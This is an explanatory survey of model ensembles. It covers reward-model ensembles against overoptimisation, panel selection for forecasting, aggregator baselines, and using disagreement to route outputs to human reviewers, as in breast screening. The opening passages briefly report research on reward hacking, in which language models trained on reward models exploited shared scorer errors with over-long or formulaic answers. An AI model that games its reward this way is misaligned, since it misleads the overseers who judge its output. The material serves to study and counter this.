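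They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt in three ways: by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest score, and by the mean minus λ times the variance. All three did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, though, choosing by the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the other two rules did not. The best λ was 0.5, but most reasonable values worked well, and four or five reward models seemed to be enough.

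When the scores were used to train the language model, not just to select among its answers, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores rose by about 150% when training used only their mean, and by about 20% when training included a variance penalty. Training on the mean apparently pushed the language model towards answers on which the scorers disagreed.

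These conditions favoured an ensemble because Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random. People can make consistent mistakes, such as preferring long answers, and every reward model trained on such labels would learn the same preference.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and looked for errors that reward models share. They pretrained five versions of a model from different random seeds at each of three sizes. They trained each version five times to score answers, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, these models were about equally accurate. But when each chose the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, but they also tended to overestimate the same answers.

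This suggests that the five reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles were less varied than they could have been. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and that both did better than a single reward model. But pretraining several models is expensive, and even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Models trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

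No value of λ corrects this type of error. If three scorers give 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9 to a long reply that deserves a 4, the variance is below 0.01 and the reply keeps nearly all of its score.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation these ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three outputs that performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with small trainable additions to a shared model were less prone to reward hacking than members that differed only in their last layer. In both designs the members share a pretrained model, so they probably also share many of the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

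Language models can also score answers without any special training. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the four models that wrote the answers also judged them, and the answer with the highest mean score was selected. This method averaged 67.4% over the four tasks, compared with 62.7% for the best model's own answers. Using a single judge gave between 62.1% and 66.4%, so using all four improved on the best single judge by only one percentage point.

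The way the judges scored mattered more. A judge that scores one answer at a time tends to repeat the same score, and one that scores several together tends to favour those at the beginning or end. Chen and colleagues therefore showed each judge three answers at a time, then the same three in reverse order, and averaged each answer's six scores. On a smaller set of questions, this raised the result from 59.7% to 66.8%, although it took about four times the computation. Position bias affects every judge similarly, so adding judges would have done little to remove it.

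### Choosing the panel

If the outputs are numbers, the decomposition is most directly useful for deciding which models should supply the candidates, before comparing them.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are numbers, since each is a probability. Suppose a model and a close copy of it both give two events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a third model gives them 0.5 and 0.9, and both events happen. Each model has an average squared error of 0.13. Averaging the first model's forecasts with its copy's leaves the error at 0.13, while averaging them with the third model's gives 0.7 for both events and an error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the ambiguity.

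Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for this effect in 113 questions from a forecasting tournament on Metaculus. They compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. They scored all 101 possible teams that make five forecasts per question, with at most three from the same model.

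The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues then measured how much the score fell if they excluded one model and chose the best team from the rest. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points and excluding the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Grok was the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

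The evidence for this team is weak. Aitchison and colleagues chose it and scored it on the same 113 questions, and the best score among 101 teams is usually partly due to luck. They give no confidence intervals, and treat the order of the models as more reliable than the point values. They also combine forecasts by the arithmetic mean but score them logarithmically. As explained earlier, the gain from combining them this way depends on the outcome, so the 1.7 points do not measure Grok's ambiguity.

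Models that answer true or false require a different method. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that if the models' errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. Diversity matters in choosing a panel only because errors are correlated.

Correlation also limits what any panel can achieve. Turkmen and colleagues imagine that each question has a difficulty that affects all models, and that each model also has its own luck. With an unlimited number of models, the luck averages out, and the majority is wrong whenever the shared difficulty makes a typical model more likely to be wrong than right. If each model has an error rate of ε and the correlation between any two models is ρ, the panel's error rate can't fall below

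Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a certain point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the limit is about 3% if ρ is 0.2, 13% if ρ is 0.55, and 19% if ρ is 0.9. The average correlation in their tests was 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on judging whether film reviews were positive.

The method starts a panel with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers give the most additional information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already on the panel. It estimates this information from labelled examples, so it can't work from disagreement alone.

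On 8,366 true-or-false medical questions, a panel of five models chosen in this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which were from OpenAI and tended to make the same mistakes. The new method selected GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Turkmen and colleagues also tried a rule that penalised any overlap between the models' answers. It added two models that were only 66% to 67% accurate straight after GPT-5-chat, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Accurate models overlap largely because they are both right, so a rule that penalises all overlap favours less accurate models.

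The better method does improve accuracy, but only slightly. In one of the runs, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the questions, and using five models reduced that error rate by little more than half a percentage point. The improvement would look much larger if the baseline were the average member of the panel, whose error rate was over 21%.

### Testing where the gain comes from

The choice of comparison matters even more when a language model, called an aggregator, reads the candidates and writes the final answer. An aggregator may do better with three candidates for reasons unrelated to their diversity. Having any good answer among them may help, or the number of times an answer appears may affect the output.

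Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, separates these effects by giving the same aggregator, GPT-5.6 Luna, four inputs for each question: no candidates, one candidate with two empty slots, one candidate repeated three times, and three separately generated candidates. For the two inputs that use a single candidate, accuracy is the average over the three possible choices of candidate.

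The main test used 200 questions from FRAMES, a set that requires combining facts from several sources. Kim ran it with two panels. The original panel consisted of Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Haiku 4.5. The stronger one consisted of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, which also had more room to reason. The aggregator's accuracy was:

| Candidates shown | Original panel | Stronger panel |
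|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three different ones | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The original panel lowered the aggregator's accuracy. Its candidates were right 21% of the time, so they could add little to an aggregator that could reach 46.5% by itself. The stronger panel's candidates were right 54.5% of the time and raised the aggregator's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points.

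How much of this change is due to diversity depends on which row we subtract:

| Gain from three different candidates over | Original panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| No candidates | −5.0 | +15.5 |
| One candidate | −3.7 | +6.7 |
| One repeated candidate | +2.7 | +3.3 |

Diversity seems harmful in the original panel and valuable in the stronger one when the baseline is a single candidate. If the baseline is a repeated candidate instead, diversity seems slightly helpful in both panels, and its value hardly changes with better candidates.

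With the stronger panel, the total gain of 15.5 points can be divided into 8.8 for seeing one candidate and 6.7 for seeing different ones, or into 12.2 for seeing a repeated candidate and 3.3 for replacing the repetitions with different answers. The divisions differ because repetition itself raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which the second division counts as part of the effect of the candidate. With the original panel, repetition lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so comparing different candidates with a repeated one makes diversity look helpful even though the panel did harm.

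Repetition probably matters because an aggregator treats three identical answers as a sign of agreement. In a separate test on 197 cases with mixed answers, Kim found that changing how often the answers appeared shifted accuracy by about 8 points. On the 200 FRAMES questions, repeating a wrong candidate from the original panel lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while repeating a right one from the stronger panel raised it by 5.8 points. But repeating a wrong candidate from the stronger panel made almost no difference, which doesn't fit this explanation. Kim calls the breakdown exploratory and doesn't claim to have found the cause.

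Neither control isolates the effect of diversity. Three different candidates give the aggregator more text than one does, and three chances at a right answer. Comparing them with a repeated candidate equalises the number of answers, but the repetition gives a false impression of agreement. Kim therefore recommends stating which control a reported gain is measured against.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a panel seems worth having. On 100 questions from another set, MultiHopRAG, panels of two models scored 9.3 points higher than a repeated candidate, 1.0 higher than a single candidate, and 3.0 lower than no candidates, though the uncertainty range for the last figure includes zero. Someone who saw only the first comparison might pay for a second model that didn't help.

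The four inputs also leave out a comparison with the best candidate alone, without an aggregator, which a buyer would want. In an earlier evaluation with a different set-up, Gemini 3.8 Flash by itself answered 61.5% of the FRAMES questions correctly, while the stronger panel and its aggregator together reached 62.0%. Kim keeps the earlier results separate, so this comparison is only rough.

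## When should disagreement send an output to a human reviewer?

Human review is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and money it takes. Disagreement among ensemble members can indicate how likely an output is to be wrong, but not how much harm the error would do or whether the reviewer would notice it. It also can't identify wrong outputs on which every member agrees.

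The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Produce several judgments of the same case, from different models or from repeated samples of one model.
2. Calculate their disagreement, for example as 1 minus the winning vote share.
3. Compare the disagreement with a threshold.
4. Accept the output automatically if the disagreement is below the threshold, and escalate it otherwise.

The difficult part is choosing the threshold.

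### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, and q the chance that it is still wrong after a review. Let C be the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Accepting the output has an expected cost of pC, and reviewing it has an expected cost of R + qC, so a review is worthwhile if

pC > R + qC, or equivalently p − q > R/C.

Suppose an error costs £100, a review costs £5, and 2% of reviewed outputs are still wrong. Reviewing an output then costs £5 + £2 = £7 on average, so it saves money only if the chance of error without it is above 7%. If an error costs £500, reviewing costs £15 on average and the threshold falls to 3%.

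The value of q includes both the errors that reviewers miss and the correct outputs that they make wrong. If a reviewer is as likely to be wrong as the model, p − q is zero and review wastes money, however much the members disagree.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, add the option of giving no answer, an idea they trace back at least to a 1957 paper by Chow. They split the expected loss of a cheap model into an irreducible (aleatoric) part, which even an ideal expert would suffer, and a reducible (epistemic) part, which the expert would avoid. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. The table applies their rule to two made-up questions, with a cost of 0.1 for asking the expert and 0.4 for giving no answer:

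| | Clear but difficult question | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reducible loss | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Cost of using the cheap model's answer | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Cost of asking the expert | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Cost of giving no answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The expert should get the difficult question. For the ambiguous one, it would be better to ask the user what they meant. Escalating whichever question had the highest total loss would send the expert the ambiguous one. Peale and colleagues found that their method did not always do much better than simpler ones. They expect it to help most when reducible and irreducible uncertainty are not strongly correlated, because otherwise the methods pick much the same cases.

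### Turning disagreement into a chance of error

The cost rule requires a probability of error, and a disagreement score isn't one. Ding's tests of GPT-4.1 showed that a vote share of 0.8 doesn't mean a 20% chance of error. The score first has to be calibrated by checking some outputs against known answers and counting the errors at each level of disagreement.

As an illustration, suppose five models judge each of 1,000 outputs, and a specialist then checks them all:

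| Models that agree | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 750 | 30 | 4% |
| Four | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Three or fewer | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If the break-even point is 7%, every output on which at least one model disagrees with the others is worth reviewing, and if it is 3%, the unanimous outputs are worth reviewing too. The threshold therefore depends partly on costs, so the same disagreement score can justify a review in one organisation but not in another.

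The cost of an error can also differ between outputs in the same batch. At £5 per review, an output with a 20% chance of an error that would cost £10 isn't worth checking. A unanimous output with a 4% chance of an error that would cost £1,000 is worth checking if review reduces that chance to 2%, because this saves £20 on average.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) examines a case of this kind, in which language models sort patients' messages by urgency. The system accepts a label if two models agree on it and otherwise sends the message to a person. For all five pairs of models, agreement was unreliable on messages that needed urgent review by a clinician. The paper suggests that software might accept self-care labels that both models agree on, with audits, but that people should check urgent and emergency labels even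 when the models agree. Its calculations assume the human reviewer is always right, which makes q zero, so they give an upper limit on how well the system could work.

A calibration table can go out of date. If a company replaces one of its models or starts receiving a new type of document, the error rate of unanimous outputs may no longer be 4%, and the disagreement scores alone won't show the change.

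### A threshold with a guarantee

A small calibration set can also be misleading by chance. If 100 labelled cases pass a threshold and five are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%. Even if the true rate were 9%, a sample of 100 would contain five or fewer errors about one time in ten.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, allow for this when setting thresholds for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. An error here is a judgment that differs from the human one. Their method works as follows:

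1. Choose a tolerable error rate, such as 15%, and a tolerable chance of exceeding it, such as 10%.
2. Start with the strictest confidence threshold. Count the errors among the labelled cases that pass it, and calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count, which was about 9% in the example above.
3. Relax the threshold in small steps, repeating the calculation each time, and stop at the last step where the highest plausible rate is within the tolerable rate.

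With these settings, the method has at least a 90% chance of finding a threshold at which the judge agrees with people on at least 85% of the cases it accepts.

Jung and colleagues measure a model's confidence by prompting it to imitate five annotators. Each prompt contains examples of a different person's judgments, and the confidence is the average probability the model gives to the winning answer. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this measure had an AUROC of 0.723 for GPT-4, compared with 0.642 for the probability from a single prompt and 0.550 for the confidence GPT-4 stated in words. The AUROC was 0.705 when the examples had random judgments, so most of the gain on this set seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

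Jung and colleagues then built a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges first, and cases on which it isn't confident go to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4 isn't confident either, the system gives no judgment. They tested the cascade on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a target of 85% agreement. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different sets of 500 labelled cases:

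| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepting a confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold from the highest plausible rate | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Trusting the model's stated confidence almost never met the target. Using the observed error rate met it in only about half of the runs, because the error rate in the labelled sample was, by chance, too low about as often as it was too high. The cascade met the target reliably, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of its judgments, but it left 36.8% of the pairs for people to judge.

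The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted cases, not to each case separately. It also assumes that the labelled cases come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption, in which different chatbots wrote the texts in the two sets, and the cascade still met its targets in over 90% of runs.

Some unanimous errors appear among the labelled cases, so they count towards the error rate. The method can therefore limit their number, but it can't identify them. In the illustrative table, 4% of unanimous outputs are wrong, so no threshold on the models' agreement could guarantee an error rate of 3%.

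### What a review budget can catch

Many organisations can't review every output for which it would pay, because they have only so many reviewers. Suppose the next 1,000 outputs follow the same pattern as in the illustrative table, though now nobody knows which ones are wrong, and the reviewers have time for 20% of them. Assume for simplicity that they recognise every error they see. The number of errors they find depends on which 200 outputs they get:

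| Outputs reviewed | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|
| 200 at random | 20 |
| 200 of the 250 contested outputs, at random | 56 |
| 200 outputs, most contested first | 60 |
| The best possible choice among contested outputs | 70 |
| The best possible choice among all outputs | 100 |

Reviewers find three times as many errors when they sort outputs by disagreement as when they choose at random. In the third row, they check all 100 outputs on which three models or fewer agree and find 40 errors. They also check 100 of the 150 outputs on which four models agree and find 20 more.

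After 250 reviews, the reviewers have checked every contested output and found all 70 errors among them. The other 30 errors have a disagreement score of zero, like the 720 right answers on which all the models agree, so a bigger budget won't find them if the team reviews only contested outputs. If the team reviewed another 250 outputs chosen at random from the unanimous ones, it would find about ten of the 30.

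Unanimous errors can be more common than in this example. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 extracted details from 400 pathology reports on children. The two models gave the same wrong answer for 504 details, or 14.0% of the total. The review system marked 772 details, or 21.4%, as high priority because the models disagreed on something clinically important. The 504 shared errors couldn't be among them because the models agreed on those answers. The system also treated some answers with the same meaning as disagreements, which created unnecessary work for reviewers.

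A better signal for choosing cases can reduce the amount of human review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a language model that decides when patients have moved on to a new course of treatment. Clinicians check its decisions until no more than 5% of them are wrong. Across 100 groups of patients, choosing cases with the paper's selection score required 28% less review than choosing them by the model's confidence. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell when the error rate reached 5%. A clinic without those answers would have to estimate the rate from a sample.

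### Auditing outputs on which everyone agrees

The simplest remedy for unanimous errors is to also review a random sample of the agreed outputs. In the example, the team could use 40 of its 200 reviews on such a sample. It would then find 52 contested errors with the other 160 reviews, instead of 60, and one or two more errors in the random sample. That is about six fewer errors in total, but the team would learn how often the outputs it normally accepts unchecked are wrong.

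One audit of 40 outputs gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the rate is 4%, the sample has about a 19% chance of containing no errors. Finding none would only show that the rate is probably below about 7%. If the team audits 40 outputs from each of ten batches, it will find about 16 errors in 400, which puts the rate at 4%, give or take two percentage points.

The team can use this estimate to correct its calibration table and to decide whether unanimous outputs also need routine review. Audits can reveal that a system has got worse even when its members agree as often as before. Audits won't directly find most unanimous errors, but these errors may share a cause. If the auditor finds that all five models relied on an outdated price list, the team can search for every output that used it.

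The sample has to be random, because reviewing only contested outputs would overstate the error rate. In the illustrative table, 28% of the contested outputs are wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs and 4% of the unanimous ones. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models compared its answers with the official labels of a language test and flagged 363 of the 4,917 items for experts to check. The paper notes that these items are not a random sample, since they are the ones on which strong models disagreed with the label. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) likewise treats its list of cases where two models disagree as a measure of workload, not of correctness.

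### Routing by expected improvement

Calibration and audits estimate p, the chance that the model is wrong, but the benefit of escalation is p − q, where q is the chance that the second judge is wrong. Escalation doesn't help if the second judge would be wrong too. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when the number of escalations is limited, the best rule is to escalate the cases with the largest expected improvement. The second judge in that paper is a stronger model, so the improvement is the strong model's chance of being right minus the weak model's.

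Neither chance is known without labels, so they look for a substitute that requires only the models' answers. For a given question, write r(y) for the probability that the answer y is right, s(y) for the probability that the strong model gives it, and v for the weak model's answer. The strong model is right with probability Σ r(y)s(y), where the sum runs over all possible answers, so the improvement is

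Σ r(y)s(y) − r(v).

This formula assumes that the strong model's random choice of answer is unrelated to any remaining randomness in the right answer. Noorani and colleagues then replace the unknown r with s, as if the strong model's probabilities were the true ones. The result is

Σ s(y)² − s(v) = (1 − s(v)) − (1 − Σ s(y)²).

The first bracket is the probability that the strong model disagrees with the weak model's answer. The second is the probability that two answers from the strong model disagree, which equals the ambiguity of one-hot votes. Noorani and colleagues call the difference corrected disagreement.

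Here are two made-up questions on which the strong model is equally likely to disagree with the weak one:

| Strong model's answers | Weak model's answer | Disagreement with the weak model | Strong model's self-disagreement | Corrected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | B | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Ten answers, 10% each | one of the ten | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the top row, the strong model clearly favors another answer, so escalation is likely to help. In the bottom row, the strong model is only guessing, so its answer will probably differ from the weak model's but is no more likely to be right.

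The substitution is only as accurate as the strong model's probabilities. Like other comparisons between models, it misses errors that both models share. If the weak model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia but the strong model always answers Sydney, the score is 1, and escalation replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Once deployed, the system can decide whether to escalate a case without running the strong model. Noorani and colleagues collect answers from both models in advance and train two small predictors on them, one for each kind of disagreement. They set the threshold on separate data so that the strong model receives the intended share of cases.

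They tested the method on mathematics, database queries, programming, and two multi-step tasks, shopping on a simulated website and calling software functions. Disagreement, corrected or not, did better than existing signals that require no labels. The correction helped on the shopping task, where the strong model was very capable, but made no significant difference on the function-calling task, where the strong model itself struggled.

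Noorani and colleagues also compared the disagreement scores with a score that gives the weak model's true chance of being right. Both disagreement scores did better when the system could escalate up to 40% of cases, because some questions are too hard for both models, and escalating them counts toward the limit without correcting anything.

A second judge must also be able to reach a different decision. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, had GPT-5.4 mini decide which medical studies belonged in a literature review. When its reply sounded unsure, they gave it the result of a separate classifier and asked again. They did this for 22.2% of the studies, and the model never changed its decision. They conclude that current language models can't sort their own cases in this way. A test of one model can't establish that,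 but asking this model again was clearly a waste of money.

### When the second judge is a person

In all their tests, Noorani and colleagues escalated to another model. Routing by expected improvement also applies to human reviewers, but the corrected disagreement score can't be used for them without changes.

The score depends on how much the second judge's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. A strong model can answer a question ten times in a minute, but a person who does so will mostly remember their previous answer. With human reviewers, the nearest equivalent is to have several people judge the same case independently, which is too expensive to do for more than a sample of cases.

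The score also counts the second judge's answers as correct. But reviewers make mistakes, and they may be better than the models at some types of case and worse at others. Their accuracy has to be measured against what later turned out to be true or an expert panel's decision.

The strong model in the derivation answers without seeing the weak model's answer, but a human reviewer usually sees it. Seeing the answer may make the reviewer more likely to approve it, or to reject it if they distrust the software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* set out to measure such effects in radiologists who knew whether an AI or a colleague had read the scan before them. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's answer would avoid the problem, but it takes longer than asking them to check that answer.

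A reviewer's error rate, q, can also depend on the length of the queue. A lower disagreement threshold sends reviewers more cases, and a larger share of them are false alarms. If reviewers get tired or start to expect that nothing is wrong, q rises, so the team can't choose the threshold and estimate q separately.

A record of past reviews is probably the most practical way to estimate the improvement. Suppose reviewers check the 100 outputs on which at most three models agreed, and 40 of those outputs are wrong. The reviewers correct 32 of the 40 but introduce errors into three that were right. Eleven outputs are now wrong, so p − q is 0.40 − 0.11 = 0.29. At £100 per error, a review saves £29 on average, much more than its cost of £5. Repeating this for outputs with other levels of agreement, including a random sample of the unanimous ones, shows which outputs are most worth reviewing.

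### Cases on which people disagree

A reviewer can correct a mistake, but people also disagree on some questions. Lu, Ji and colleagues note in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) that in tasks such as detecting sarcasm or offensive language, uncertainty often comes from differences between people as well as from model error.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to predict which social media posts divide people. Five agents moderated posts from a hate speech dataset. All five used the same model, GPT-5.4 Nano, but their prompts emphasised different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification.

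Wawer and Chudziak then sorted 1,000 test posts by whether at least four of the five agents made the same decision and by how similar their justifications were. They had chosen the dividing line for similarity on 200 other posts. The right-hand column of the table shows how much the human annotators of the posts disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Agents' decisions | Agents' justifications | Posts | Average disagreement among people |
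|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about posts on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that in such cases the agents understand the post in the same way but weigh competing values differently. This pattern had an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying the quarter of posts on which people disagreed most, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the agents' votes. When all five agents had the same prompt, the pattern was no better than the similarity of their reasons alone.

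These figures measure how well the method predicts disagreement among human annotators, not errors by the model. If every annotator considers a post hateful and all five agents vote to keep it, the agents are wrong, but the post counts as one that doesn't need review. Annotators may also have disagreed because a post was unclear or lacked context, or because some of them were careless. Wawer and Chudziak didn't involve professional moderators or measure how much the results would vary if the agents judged the same posts again.

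The pattern in the table would be hard to turn into a review policy. The agents disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, far too many to escalate if the aim is to save work. Escalating only the 127 posts in the bottom row would miss at least half of the quarter of posts on which people disagreed most. A single moderator could settle a divisive post only by personal opinion, so a panel or a clearer policy might be more suitable.

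Jung and colleagues' cascade also tended to leave the more divisive cases to people. On average, 82% of human annotators sided with the majority on the pairs it declined to judge, compared with 90% on the pairs it judged. Another reviewer might therefore well decide differently on some of the cases that a confidence threshold sends to a reviewer.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to direct experts to cases they can clarify. Lail works for Composo AI, a company that sells evaluation software. The judge is a language model that predicts how a group of people would divide over a question. More labels can reduce the judge's uncertainty about what the group thinks (epistemic uncertainty), but not real division within the group (aleatoric uncertainty). The labels are meant to correct the estimate for the question being reviewed, not to improve the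 judge, as they would in active learning.

The method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels and adds the real labels to it. In the main test, each prediction was worth about five labels. One new label therefore makes up a sixth of the evidence for a question with no real labels, and a sixteenth for a question with ten. The new label is likely to be more useful for the question with none, even if the answers to both questions are equally divided.

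Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs went to experts, choosing them by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed almost as much error, 14.3 units compared with 15.0 for the ignorance method. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so they differed mainly in how many labels they had. The test supports separating ignorance from real disagreement, but it doesn't show that the more complicated method is needed.

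Asking the judge how confident it was did not work. In another experiment, the judge predicted the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description made its predictions almost perfect.

### AI as a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening in Britain has long used disagreement to decide which cases need another look. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers decide. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

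Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens if an AI system from Google replaces the second reader. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, so the results didn't affect anyone's care, but 22 readers carried out the arbitration as they would in practice. The researchers also knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer in the following three years or so:

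| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer not recalled | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Replacing one reader halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 53%. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Applying that assumption to the counts in the table gives a fall of about 34%. The AI couldn't process the images of a further 8.7% of women, who would still need two human readers.

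Other studies of old mammograms also found more arbitration but less work overall. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, arbitration readings rose by 60.3% and total reading time fell by 32.1%. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, but the estimated workload still fell by 30% to 45%. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulations based on old data may underestimate the amount of arbitration.

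Neither the human reader nor the AI flagged about 250 of the 723 cancers in Warren and colleagues' study, so these cases never reached arbitration. They correspond to the 30 unanimous errors in the illustrative example. Many were found only between screenings or at the next screening three years later, and some may not have been visible on the original images. Later diagnoses serve as an audit here because they reveal errors in cases that both readers had cleared.

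When the AI was the second reader, disagreement brought more cancers to arbitration, but the arbitrators dismissed many of them. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after that screening. Of the cancers that appeared between screenings, at least one reader flagged 32.4%, but only 8.8% led to a recall after arbitration. As a result, the AI didn't lead to noticeably earlier detection.

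The arbitrators had reasons to doubt the AI. Only about 7% of the cases they saw were cancers, and they correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer. They also overruled it on 84 cancers with a recorded location. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these, and in another 20 it had marked harmless areas as well as the cancer. The AI also didn't compare the images with earlier ones, which the arbitrators often had. Warren and colleagues suggest that the software should make this comparison, mark fewer harmless areas, and show a confidence level for each mark, so that arbitrators can better tell which warnings to believe.
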